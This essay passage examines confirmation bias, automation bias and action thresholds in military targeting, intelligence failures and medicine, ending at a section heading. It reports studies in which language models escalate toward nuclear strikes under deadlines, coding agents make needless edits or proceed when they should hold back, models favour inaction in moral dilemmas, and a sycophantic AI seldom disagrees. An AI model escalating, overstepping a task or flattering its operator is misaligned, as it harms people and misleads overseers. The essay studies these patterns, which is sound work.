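The second experiment gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers worked through 48 questions each. For each question, they stated their confidence, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and then searched the web for about 20 minutes. Half also received the model's suggestions about what to look up. The two groups were right 73 and 74 percent of the time, and GPT-4's answers were right 75 percent of the time. Ten people who had no AI averaged 73 percent, and the best two beat all 106 freelancers.

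The freelancers became more confident in the AI's answer after their own research, even when the answer was wrong. Offering later participants a $15 bonus for each correct answer did not prevent this.

Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise to confirmation bias, and suggest that people may have taken support for any part of the AI's answer as support for its conclusion. One of their Lojban questions shows how this could happen. Its two possible translations differed only in whether one word meant "cry" or "scream", but the AI's answer explained the whole sentence. Someone who looked up the other words would have found that the AI had explained them correctly, but this was no evidence about which translation was right.

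Web results may also have misled people on the same questions the model got wrong. A fairer test of confirmation bias would have the AI recommend the right answer to half the participants and the wrong one to the rest, then give everyone the same time to search. If web results caused the errors, searching should move both groups toward the same answer.

Both models are now old, and a current one would make fewer mistakes on such questions, but people would not necessarily catch more of those that remain. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera in which people made more automation-bias errors with consistently very accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied. Recchia and colleagues cite a review by Vaccaro and others of 106 experiments, in which people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. But where people outperformed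 the AI, the combination did better than either.

### Advice that agrees and advice that does not

Many of these experiments ask people to judge a case they have just seen for the first time. An operator who has followed a truck all day already has a view of what it is carrying, and may accept advice that agrees with that view and resist advice that doesn't. If so, an operator who believes the truck is carrying a launcher would show automation bias when the AI wrongly identifies a launcher, and algorithm aversion when it correctly identifies sprinklers. This might also explain why studies that average over agreement and disagreement get mixed results.

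Suppose an operator has good grounds for being 70 percent sure that a truck is carrying a launcher, and the AI advisor is right 80 percent of the time whatever the truck is carrying. The operator's confidence should rise to 90 percent if the AI agrees and fall to 37 percent if it disagrees. But if the operator gives agreement its full weight, a likelihood ratio of 4, and treats disagreement as if the ratio were only 1.5, then disagreement lowers confidence only to 61 percent, and the operator still thinks the truck is probably carrying a launcher.

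In this example, the AI agrees with the operator 62 percent of the time. An operator who weighed its answers properly would still be 70 percent confident on average after asking, but the selective operator averages 79 percent. Asking the AI therefore tends to raise the selective operator's confidence, even though the AI is honest and usually right.

When an AI contradicts a well-informed operator, the operator has some reason to suspect that the AI is a poor one, and may sensibly trust it less next time. But if the AI is equally reliable about launchers and pipe, the operator should discount its answer by exactly the same amount whether it agrees with them ("launcher") or disagrees ("pipe").

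Direct evidence for selective acceptance is scarce. The closest test cited in this research is a 2024 study by Rosbach and others, which found confirmation bias when AI was introduced into pathology, according to Recchia and colleagues. Physicians in Kostopoulou's study distorted their readings of neutral findings. People could plausibly do the same with AI advice, but the findings in that study did not come from an AI.

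The aircraft experiment had most of what a direct test needs, because it recorded a first answer and then gave advice that agreed or disagreed with it at random. However, the analysis counted only changes of answer, so it would not show any extra confidence that cadets gained from agreement. Recchia and colleagues did record confidence, but they split their results by whether the AI was right, not by whether it agreed with the person's earlier view. Their second experiment suggests that people defend a hypothesis once an AI has given it to them, which is different from defending their own.

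*Black Box Warfare* is further from a direct test. It reports approval of strikes, so it shows some reluctance to accept an AI's case for acting, but not what the same officers would do if they already favoured a strike and the AI advised against it. The clinicians in the 2023 experiment saw the biased predictions without first committing to a diagnosis. A sycophantic AI would also seldom disagree with an operator, so the operator would rarely have any advice to resist.

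The aircraft experiment could become a direct test if participants also stated how sure they were before and after receiving the advice. They would also need to be more invested in their answers, because a cadet who has looked at a plane for ten seconds has much less reason to defend a judgment than a crew that has followed a car for eight hours.

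## How belief turns into action

An inflated estimate does harm only when it passes the level of confidence at which someone is willing to strike. People in a pipeline can therefore cause a wrongful strike by becoming too confident, by requiring too little confidence before acting, or by doing both.

### The action threshold

The action threshold is the probability above which acting is better than waiting. It follows from what the two possible mistakes cost. Let p be the probability that a target is real, C_A the cost of striking a false target and C_W the cost of leaving a real one alone. Correct decisions cost nothing. A strike is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_A. Waiting is a mistake with probability p, so its expected cost is p × C_W. Striking is better when

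(1 − p) × C_A < p × C_W, which is the same as p > C_A / (C_A + C_W).

If the harm of a wrongful strike is 9 and the harm of wrongful waiting is 1, the threshold for striking is 90 percent. If fear of an attack raises the harm assigned to wrongful waiting to 4, the threshold falls to 9/13, or about 69 percent.

In the warehouse example, one informant's report justified a probability of 24 percent, but an analyst who counted it three times reached 92 percent. Because the threshold for striking is 90 percent, the miscount changes the decision from waiting to striking. At the correct probability, striking has an expected loss of 6.8, compared with 0.24 for waiting.

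The operator in the truck case reached 88 percent confidence on evidence that supported less than 31 percent. At that confidence, the operator would wait if the threshold for striking were 90 percent but strike if it were 69 percent. Fear alone would not have led to a strike, because for evidence worth 31 percent to justify one, the loss from wrongly waiting would have to be about 20, more than twice the loss from a wrongful strike.

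Fear can be a good reason to lower the threshold for acting. Three days before the Kabul drone strike, a bomber had killed more than 180 people at the airport, and officers who would strike at 70 percent confidence to prevent another such attack may be right. But they should then record their confidence as 70 percent. If they convince themselves that it is 90, nobody who reads the file later can tell how much of that figure came from fear rather than evidence.

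A high threshold for striking also means that few files meet it, so random errors produce more wrongful strikes than wrongful waiting. Suppose the evidence justifies a strike in 50 of 1,000 files, and mistakes reverse 5 percent of the decisions in those 50 and 5 percent in the other 950. The result is about 48 wrongful strikes and two or three cases of wrongful waiting, even though nobody in the pipeline leans toward striking.

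Waiting also usually leaves open the option of acting later. *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) proposes a controller for AI agents that chooses between acting, gathering evidence, asking for clarification and handing over to a person. The controller has to consider the drawbacks of getting more information and whether that information would change the decision. Suppose another hour of watching the car in Kabul would have settled what it was, but with a one in five chance of losing track of it. If letting a real bomber go counts as a harm of 4, waiting the hour counts as only a fifth of that, and an immediate strike makes sense only if the probability of a bomber is above 92 percent.

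The formula helps show how a mistaken belief can lead to a strike, but the legal scholar Jessica Dorsey would object to putting any of this into numbers. The law of war forbids attacks that would cause civilian harm excessive in relation to the expected military advantage, so it may be unlawful to strike even a target identified with certainty. In *Proportionality under Pressure*, Dorsey (2025) argues that figures such as a cut-off for civilian deaths already displace the judgment this rule requires, and that decision-support systems could make the problem worse. Her argument is a strong objection to deciding strikes by formula.

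### Why flags travel further than their absence

A targeting pipeline exists to produce targets. A flag from the detector leads to a new folder, but the analyst usually has nothing to write up after a pass with no flags.

Suppose a drone films the same truck on five days, and the detector from the truck case flags it on one of them. The flag alone raises the probability of a launcher from 10 to 31 percent. But the detector misses only 20 percent of launcher trucks and correctly ignores 80 percent of pipe trucks, so each day without a flag cuts the odds of a launcher to a quarter of what they were. All five days together put the probability below 0.2 percent. An analyst who receives only the flag overestimates that probability by a factor of more than 150, even if they interpret the flag correctly.

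This assumes that the truck's load stays the same and that the detector's errors on different days are independent. Under the same assumptions, a harmless truck has a 67 percent chance of being flagged at least once in five passes. If the pipeline keeps only the flags, more surveillance fills the folders with pipe trucks when it should improve identification.

Selection also changes the question people ask. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that such systems shape the options before a human sees them. In their illustration, the software gives an analyst a ranked list of targets. The analyst picks one and asks for strike options, and new intelligence then suggests that the target is about to move. The officers weigh the risk of its escape against the danger to civilians, but nobody goes back to ask whether it is a target. The example is invented to explain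 what the software does, but it is easy to imagine a real team skipping the same question.

Software can also add candidates that no person would have noticed. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes the 2019 American raid on the Syrian compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State. Project Maven's software detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack that killed two men and maimed a third. The survivor said they were farm workers driving home from an olive press, but the US military rejected his claim. The software had correctly detected a vehicle, but the observers who missed it presumably had not seen where it came from, which might have been the best evidence of what it was.

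### Deadlines and fear

An officer can leave a doubtful target alone without deciding anything, unless there is a deadline, such as when a strike list is finalized. An unresolved target must then be either included or left out, and whoever leaves it out lets the opportunity pass and may have to explain why.

A deadline can be a sound reason to act, since waiting has worse consequences when there will be no second chance, but it can also leave too little time to check. In *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, Oliverio (2026) reports that witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions.

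Language models may react to deadlines as well. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Their options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war, which scored 1,000, and tactical nuclear strikes began at 450. GPT-5.2's median peak score was 175 in games without a deadline and 900 in games with one. Claude Sonnet 4 peaked at around 850 in both.

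Rosen and Anderson-Samways take research of this kind to show that leading models in general have a pronounced bias toward escalation under time pressure. Payne's results support a narrower claim, because only GPT-5.2 changed so dramatically. The deadlines also belonged to particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed. Escalating also worked for GPT-5.2, which won none of its open-ended games but three quarters of those with a deadline. This suggests that restraint really had become a worse strategy under the rules. More troubling, no model ever chose any of the eight available concessions, however badly it was losing.

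*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing fear. The researchers asked eight models what a state should do in 76 crises, with and without added sentences warning that the state's survival was at stake and mentioning a nuclear strike as a possible response. When the added text mentioned a strategic strike, three models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons 4 to 8 percentage points more often. The other five did not change significantly.

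The sentences mention a strike as well as a danger, so the increase may come from the mention of a strike rather than the danger. There is also no correct answer to compare the models' answers with. Their answers were also inconsistent. A model gave the same answer in all five runs of a prompt only 43 percent of the time, and for 24 percent of prompts it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An operator who asks a model once may therefore get a recommendation that the next run would contradict.

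### Effort already spent

The hours a crew has spent following a car don't appear in the formula, because neither striking nor waiting can recover them. People often take such hours into account anyway. Escalation of commitment means putting more into a course of action because of what one has already put into it, when its prospects no longer justify continuing.

The formula can show what this does to a decision. Suppose that dropping the case costs the people involved 2 in embarrassment and wasted work, whether or not the target is real. They then strike when

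p > (C_A − 2) / (C_A + C_W).

With the original losses of 9 and 1, their threshold for acting falls from 90 to 70 percent. They may believe they are weighing only the danger.

The FBI laboratory stood by its identification of Brandon Mayfield when the Spanish police disagreed, which fits this pattern. Accepting the Spanish result would have meant admitting that several senior examiners were wrong. But examiners who were overconfident from the start would have done the same, so the case is not evidence for one explanation over the other.

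Carrying out a plan takes attention away from checking whether the plan is right. In the last two minutes before the Kabul strike, the strike cell had to aim a missile and choose when to fire it, which may be part of the reason the cell did not notice the child in the video.

Something similar may happen in AI agents. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) tracked models' beliefs and preferred actions as they reasoned through simple grid worlds described in text. The models' reported uncertainty fell as they came closer to committing to an action, but changes in belief did not consistently explain changes in preference. The models also often represented relevant information more reliably than they used it. Grid worlds are very different from air strikes, but an operator should be wary of reading a model's confidence late in its reasoning as a sign that it has found new evidence.

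### When a cascade leads to waiting

None of this makes confirmation cascades inherently aggressive. Two of the best-known intelligence failures ended in waiting.

On 6 October 1973, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel. Israeli military intelligence had believed that Egypt would not go to war until it could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. Its analysts interpreted the Egyptian buildup along the Suez Canal as an exercise. A day before the attack, they still considered war improbable. Israel had also raised its readiness that spring for an attack that never came, which made another alarm harder to justify.

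Calling up reserves for nothing is expensive, but Israel was caught unprepared and lost more than 2,500 soldiers in the war that followed. If being caught unprepared is 19 times as bad as mobilising needlessly, the action threshold is 5 percent, and a government should mobilise whenever the probability of war is higher. "Low probability" could easily mean more than 5 percent, so a commander who took the phrase as a reason to wait would be making a further mistake, acting on the analysts' wording without weighing the harm of each error.

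Fifty years later, Israeli intelligence still had the devil's-advocate unit it set up after the failure of 1973, but it believed that Hamas, the armed group that ruled Gaza, was deterred and did not want a major war. According to the New York Times, Israeli officials had obtained a Hamas plan for a large attack more than a year in advance and judged it beyond the group's abilities. In July 2023, an analyst warned that a Hamas exercise closely resembled the plan, and a colonel dismissed the warning. On 7 October, Hamas-led gunmen killed about 1,200 people and took about 250 hostages.

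Hindsight affects these cases as much as mistaken strikes. Armies write many plans they never carry out, and analysts who dismiss them are usually right. Still, the Israeli analysts treated contrary evidence much as the analysts in Kabul treated Ahmadi's errands, interpreting a build-up as an exercise and an exercise as posturing.

In medicine, an early judgment of "nothing serious" can have the same effect. Suppose missing a heart attack does nine times as much harm as a needless test. Testing is then worthwhile when the chance of a heart attack is above 10 percent. If a triage note of "anxiety" lowers a doctor's estimate from 20 percent to 5 percent, the doctor sends the patient home without a test. A label can also discourage one test while encouraging another, as the triage notes that mentioned heart failure seem to have done.

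The direction of a cascade therefore depends on the first label and on what the pipeline produces. A label of "possible launcher" leads toward a strike in an organisation that produces target lists, while a label of "no war this year" leads toward another similar assessment in an organisation that issues assessments regularly. An organisation's official purpose does not reliably predict the direction. The Israeli warning service existed to raise alarms, but it failed to raise them in time.

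### Strikes in Somalia after Project Maven arrived

If AI makes it easier to find targets, the number of strikes should rise even if officers judge each target as carefully as before. Shabibi looked for this effect in Somalia, where Project Maven arrived in December 2017. The analysis, a joint project of Airwars and The Intercept, compares strikes that Airwars attributed to the United States in the two years on either side of that date. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) gives the figures.

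| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the rise in deaths came from the rise in strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, which accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, from one in seven to one in five, but one in seven of 64 strikes is only about nine, so this increase could easily be due to chance.

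Maven's contribution is much harder to determine. In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities". According to The Intercept (2020), this removed a rule requiring near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. In the formula's terms, the government lowered the action threshold shortly before the software began to supply more candidates. Either change could produce more strikes, and together they could produce more than either would alone.

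Later figures suggest that policy strongly affects the number of strikes. Common Dreams quotes a count of 63 American strikes in Somalia in 2019 and only 51 in all four years of Joe Biden's presidency. Project Maven continued throughout, but better software did not keep the number high when the government wanted fewer strikes. Trump then loosened the rules again, and the United States carried out 124 strikes in 2025, according to *US Africa Command Says It Has Launched 68 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026).

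The Pentagon classifies which strikes used Maven, so outsiders cannot compare strikes with and without it. Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence that AI reduced civilian harm in Somalia. That is a fair answer to advocates who say AI makes war more precise, but the same figures do not establish that AI increased the harm. According to Bot Mutiny, Maven's first models detected objects with less than 30 percent accuracy in unfamiliar terrain, but developers had trained them on footage from Somalia, so they may have done better there.

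### Whether language models lean toward acting

Experiments on language models point in opposite directions, depending on whether researchers ask for moral advice or assign a task.

In moral dilemmas, models tend to favour inaction. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) found that models had a stronger omission bias than people, which is a preference for harm through inaction over equivalent harm through action. For *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) wrote 218 dilemmas in two versions each. In one dilemma, a friend can put down a badly injured deer. The friend waits for the word to go ahead in one version, and will go ahead unless told to stop in the other. A model that favours putting the deer down should answer yes to giving the word and no to stopping the friend. Answering no to both shows a preference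 for inaction, whatever happens to the deer.

The eight models in the study did this in 6 to 55 percent of dilemmas. They intervened both times in only 1 to 8 percent, except for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which did so in 23 percent. Larger models in the same family showed less omission bias. But the apparent preference for inaction may partly be a preference for the word "no", because inaction always meant answering "no", and Cheung and colleagues found that most models tend to say "no" to moral dilemmas however the question is phrased.

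Models given a task behave differently. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents reports of 200 software bugs that had already been fixed. The agents should have left the program alone, but they made unnecessary changes in 35 to 65 percent of cases, sometimes after realising that the bug was gone. The wording of the instruction made a large difference.

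| Instruction | Sonnet 4.6 left the program alone | GPT-5.4 mini left the program alone |
|---|---|---|
| The bug report only | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit the program to fix the bug | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it or leave the program alone | 80.5% | 88.5% |

Telling the agents to check first helped only when the instruction also said that doing nothing was acceptable. Gloaguen and colleagues call the problem an action bias, but another of their tests complicates that description. Sonnet 4.6 changed the program in 29 percent of cases when a bug was only partly fixed, compared with 35 percent when no change was needed. The partly fixed bugs may have been harder to spot. Even so, the agent's main problem seems to be telling working programs from broken ones, and the instruction that reduced needless changes also made it leave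 more broken programs alone.

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two mistakes more directly. It used 263 pairs of tasks that differed in one detail, so that an agent should complete one task and decline the other or ask a question about it. Seventeen models were right an average of 80.6 percent of the time when they should have acted and 59.1 percent when they should have held back. Only Claude Opus 4.7 did better at holding back than at acting.

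The gap overstates how often the agents wrongly went ahead. In the runs where they should have held back, they went ahead about 22 percent of the time. In another 17.8 percent, they took no harmful action but were marked wrong because they didn't say they were declining.

Two of the other results bear on confirmation cascades. Conflicting evidence was the hardest of the eight reasons for holding back, and the models handled both tasks correctly in only 28 percent of those pairs. They were also about as likely to hold back from writing a report as from an action that would change something, such as sending money. A sensible decision-maker would demand more certainty before an action that is hard to reverse, because a mistake would do more harm, but the models did not reliably do so.

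Training and testing may encourage agents to proceed. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) describes a "compliance bias" in current evaluations, which reward agents for continuing and count a pause as a defect. This would explain why a model can be overly cautious when asked about a dilemma but too quick to act when given a task, although the studies used different models and none involved a real strike. If the pattern carries over to targeting, a model is more likely to object when an operator asks "Should we strike this truck?" than when the operator asks for a strike plan.

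## Procedures that test a conclusion before it is acted on

The coding agents made fewer needless changes when their instructions told them to check first and allowed them to do nothing. Organisations have used similar procedures with people for decades. Intelligence agencies teach analysts to fill in tables of evidence, crime laboratories hide one examiner's answer from the next, and armies appoint officers to disagree. Most of these procedures spread because they sounded sensible, and researchers tested them later or not at all.

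### A matrix of competing hypotheses

Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, designed the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) to counter confirmation bias. The analyst lists every plausible explanation and all the evidence, then marks whether each item is consistent or inconsistent with each explanation. The analyst discards items that fit every explanation equally well, then picks the explanation with the least evidence against it, regardless of how much evidence supports it. Finally, the analyst checks how far the conclusion depends on a few items and writes down what future observations would support or overturn it.

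Here is a simple matrix for the truck outside the barn, with a well-drilling rig added as a third possibility.

| Evidence | Rocket launcher | Irrigation pipe | Drilling rig |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detector flags the tube as a launcher | Consistent | Inconsistent | Inconsistent |
| Men carry long objects to the truck | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| The truck drives to a field with sprinklers | Inconsistent | Consistent | Inconsistent |
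| Items against | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The matrix helps with the middle row because an analyst who has to fill in all three columns can see that the loading fits each of them, and is less likely to report it as a resupply. But the method doesn't account for base rates (how common each explanation is to begin with), so the launcher and the pipe tie, even though about nine in ten such trucks in this district carry pipe.

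The table also doesn't prevent double counting. If the analyst adds the earlier label, "possible launcher", as a fourth row, it counts against the pipe and the rig. The launcher then becomes the preferred explanation, even though the label came from the flag already counted in the first row. A careful analyst would leave the label out, but the table doesn't prompt anyone to check where an item came from.

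*The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) tested the method, known as ACH, on 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation. A randomly chosen half had a half-day of ACH training. All 50 then had to work out which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to, given each tribe's share of the population and how common 12 characteristics, such as the language spoken, were in each tribe. By Bayes' rule, the most likely tribe had a probability of 46 percent and the runner-up 31 percent.

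| Result | Trained in ACH | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Identified all 12 items of evidence | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Considered how well items separated the hypotheses | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Used the base rates | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Applied their scoring rule consistently | 1 of 25 | 4 of 9 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own earlier judgments | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |
| Chose the likeliest tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

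(The untrained group is smaller in some rows because not everyone's notes allowed a judgment.) The training made analysts more thorough about the evidence but no more accurate. Random guessing would have been right a quarter of the time. When the trained analysts listed future observations to watch for, about as many would confirm their conclusion as would refute it.

Only five of the 25 trained analysts followed Heuer's central rule, which is to count only the inconsistent evidence. The experiment therefore tests the method as people use it after a short course, which is arguably what matters to an agency. Agencies depart from the rule too. Dhami and colleagues point out that a British defence handbook teaches analysts to score how likely each item of evidence is under each hypothesis and add up the scores.

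The task supplied all four hypotheses, so it could not test whether ACH helps people think of explanations they would otherwise have missed. The analysts also had no earlier assessment to defend. Dhami and colleagues argue that a method that fails on a neat problem is unlikely to do better on a messy one. This argument is convincing about weighing evidence, but less so about listing alternatives. In Kabul, for example, just listing "aid worker" as a hypothesis might have helped.

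Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, also found that ACH did not improve accuracy, but they were reporting further answers from the same 50 people, so the two papers should not count as independent tests. When they adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100 percent and then averaged them across analysts, the error fell by 61 percent. This takes a spreadsheet and no training, but it requires analysts to give numerical probabilities, and averaging helps much less when everyone has started from the same label.

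Two separate experiments found no clear benefit from analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, gave 227 people evidence of varying reliability, and those using ACH did no better than those using no technique. Another experiment tested the version that Britain's Cabinet Office teaches, with a scenario adapted from the American intelligence on Iraq's weapons. ACH made no statistically significant difference to how many participants showed confirmation bias, or to how many gave items undue weight because of their place in the sequence. That experiment was small, so it had only a 44 percent chance of detecting a medium-sized benefit. ACH may help a little in some settings, but an agency has little basis for treating a completed ACH matrix as evidence that its analysts have overcome bias.

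### Judging before seeing the answer

Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) is meant to improve how analysts reason about what they already know, whereas linear sequential unmasking controls what they know and when. A fingerprint examiner first studies only the crime-scene print, marks its features and records how confident they are. The examiner then sees the suspect's print, and the procedure limits what they may change afterwards. In blind verification, a second examiner gives an answer without knowing the first one's.

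Unmasking is meant to stop examiners from reading features of the clear print into the blurred one, as they did in the Mayfield case. Dror reports that the FBI laboratory put more emphasis on a linear approach at least partly because of that error. According to *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, an expanded version for other kinds of expert work puts the least biasing, most objective and most relevant information first, so a handwriting expert would study the disputed document before seeing anything the suspect wrote.

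There is good evidence of the confirmation bias that these procedures address. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an early experiment in which fingerprint examiners changed 17 percent of their earlier judgments after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. Only six examiners took part, so the 17 percent was a handful of judgments, but later studies found similar effects. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a review that found 29 studies, across 14 forensic disciplines, in which confirmation bias influenced experts.

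These experiments show that context can change a judgment, but not how many wrong identifications a laboratory avoids by adopting the procedure. Measuring that would require sending the laboratory test cases with known answers before and after the change.

Some forensic scientists argue that context makes decisions more accurate. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* counters with a mathematical model by the legal scholar Bill Thompson, in which irrelevant information leads examiners to declare a match on weaker evidence and markedly raises the risk of convicting an innocent person. An examiner who knows about a confession may well be right more often, since most people who confess are guilty. But a jury that also hears about the confession would then count it twice, like the DNA evidence in the bite-mark example.

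Unmasking avoids much of this dispute for relevant information because it delays the information instead of withholding it. In the truck case, a second analyst could receive the footage without the label and write down what the men and the truck did, and a probability. After reading the first analyst's note, the second analyst would write down a new probability. The difference between the two figures would show a commander how far the label had moved the second analyst's estimate.

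This is difficult in practice because an analyst told to watch a particular truck can guess that somebody suspects it. Similarly, if a laboratory sends only identifications for verification, the verifier knows the first examiner's answer as soon as a print arrives. Mixing in other trucks or prints would hide this information, but one decoy for every real case doubles the work. Forensic analysts have also had little concrete guidance on how to apply the method to casework, so CSAFE's *A Practical Tool for Information Management in Forensic Decisions*, from an American forensic statistics centre, offers a worksheet.

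### Assigned and sincere dissent

A devil's advocate's job is to argue against the prevailing view. Pope Sixtus V created the role for the Catholic Church in the late sixteenth century (Marchio, 2023, *Analytical Tradecraft*). American intelligence agencies tried to set up their own devil's advocate programme after the Arab–Israeli war of 1973. A red team is a group that does similar work, often by thinking through a plan as the enemy would.

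The psychologist Charlan Nemeth has tested whether it matters if a dissenter is sincere. Spirituality & Health's *How to make the best decisions* (2018) describes one such experiment. Each participant discussed compensation in a legal case with others whose arguments the researchers had written in advance. Two of the others agreed with the participant that compensation should be low. A third either agreed as well, sincerely argued for a high sum, or argued for a high sum because the experimenter had asked them to play devil's advocate. The sincere dissenter and the devil's advocate used identical arguments.

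Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, report that in an earlier study a devil's advocate mainly led people to think of further support for their original view. In the 2001 experiment, they compared a sincere minority with three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose real opinion was unknown, one known to believe the assigned position, and one known to believe the opposite. The sincere minority prompted more and better solutions than all three, including the advocate who believed the assigned position.

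Nemeth told Behavioral Scientist, in *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, that a majority's power lies in its unanimity, and that one person who challenges it frees others to think, even if that person is wrong. Someone who is only playing devil's advocate may not break the unanimity, since everyone may assume that person privately agrees with the majority.

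Decision-makers also have a rational reason to discount assigned dissent. An advocate who must object to every assessment will do so whether or not it is true, so the fact that they object has a likelihood ratio of 1, and only the content of their argument can count as evidence. An objection from a colleague who normally agrees is itself evidence that the assessment may be wrong.

These experiments counted thoughts and rated solutions, but did not test whether groups became better at finding the right answer. Assigned dissent may also be useful when nobody sincerely disagrees. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, compared using a devil's advocate with dialectical inquiry, in which a group debates a plan against a counter-plan built on opposing assumptions. Among 25 groups, those with a devil's advocate produced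 better assumptions but took longer, and a strike cell following a moving car might not have that time.

### The warnings of September 2023

Israel's devil's-advocate unit, Ipcha Mistabra, has been right about important things. In the 2006 war in Lebanon, a missile killed four people on an Israeli naval vessel. The ship's anti-missile system was off because naval intelligence did not believe that Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, had such missiles. According to Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *Devil's advocacy and cyber security*, the unit had argued that reports showed Hezbollah had them.

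In September 2023, before Hamas attacked on 7 October, the head of the Israeli military's Devil's Advocate Unit challenged the belief that Hamas was deterred. According to The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*, he sent written assessments on 21 and 26 September, made the same case at an annual strategy session on the 26th, and repeated it the next day at a debate before the head of military intelligence. He argued that Hamas would soon start a confrontation because Israel and Saudi Arabia were moving toward normal relations and the rival Palestinian Authority was recovering. By his account, both assessments went to all the decision-makers in the army and the government.

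Most of this comes from a letter that the officer wrote two months after the attack, when he had good reason to stress his warnings. He apparently gave no date, place or method, but his argument was specific enough to justify another look at the assessment. *One Year Later, Lessons from Israel's October 7 Intelligence Failures*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, says that senior officials ignored both papers and that the unit had shrunk to a handful of staff.

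The unit's position within military intelligence makes it easy to ignore. INSS's *Intelligence Supervision* reviews a 2023 book about the unit, written with access to internal documents. The book describes how work meant to unsettle analysts strains the unit's relations with them, and how a small department cannot keep up with all the material they produce. The unit's effectiveness depended heavily on how far the chief of military intelligence trusted its head, which is a weak basis for a check whose main purpose is to tell the chief that he is wrong.

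The wider climate may have mattered more than the unit's size. The historian Uri Bar-Joseph told Milshtein (2026), in *50 years and one day*, that many people in military intelligence warned of danger in 1973, but in 2023 most of the directorate was wrong. The devil's advocate, whose job was to dissent, was nearly alone in doing so in 2023.

Leaders also learn to ignore a unit that raises many false alarms, even when its warnings are worth acting on. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance of an attack in any month, and the unit warns before half of all attacks but also in 10 percent of quiet months. A warning then raises the probability to 9 percent. That is above the 5 percent threshold for mobilising in the example from 1973, yet ten warnings in eleven would be false. Leaders who mobilised each time would probably soon stop. They could respond to each warning with a cheaper measure, such as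 keeping more troops on the border for a few weeks.

The Cipher Brief recommends training all analysts in structured techniques instead of relying on a few official contrarians. The trials of ACH give little reason to expect this training to help much. The Cipher Brief's other suggestion, a channel for junior staff to send dissenting views to senior leaders without fear of retaliation, fits the research on sincere dissent better. In 2023, the analyst who recognised the Hamas exercise for what it was held a sincere contrary view without being assigned one.

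### Checklists and second thoughts in medicine

Medical teachers have tried smaller versions of these procedures. A checklist reminds the doctor of diagnoses that could explain a complaint. A diagnostic time-out is a pause to ask what else the illness could be. Deliberate reflection is more thorough and resembles ACH, since the doctor writes down the findings for and against each possible diagnosis, and any expected findings that are missing.

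Reflection has helped correct errors caused by a misleading first impression. In an experiment by Sílvia Mamede and colleagues, second-year hospital residents made more mistakes on cases that resembled a different disease they had recently seen. They corrected many of these mistakes when they reviewed the cases using structured reflection. However, the experiment included only 18 second-year residents, and the researchers had deliberately set up the misleading resemblance.

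Slowing down without such a structure seems to achieve little. Extra time does not help a doctor identify a disease they never learned to recognise. Geoffrey Norman and colleagues told some residents to work quickly and others to be careful. The careful group took longer, but both groups got about 45 percent of the diagnoses right. Jonathan Sherbino and colleagues taught medical students to recognise particular biases and to keep looking after a first diagnosis, but the trained students did no better than the others.

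The value of a checklist depends on what is on it. In an experiment by Juliane Kämmer and colleagues, medical students diagnosed about half the cases correctly without a list and about three quarters with a list that included the right diagnosis. When the list left it out, they did slightly worse than with no list, though that difference could be due to chance. An agency that printed standard alternatives on every target folder would face the same problem. A list of "launcher, decoy, irrigation pipe" would help with the truck, but not with a building inside a naval compound that might have become a school.

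All these experiments used written or computer-based cases, and in each the doctor or student checked their own thinking. Someone who has already distorted a neutral finding will copy the distorted version into the table. A time-out may work better if a colleague fills in the column for the alternative, though that would take a second doctor's time.

### Targeting reforms after Kabul

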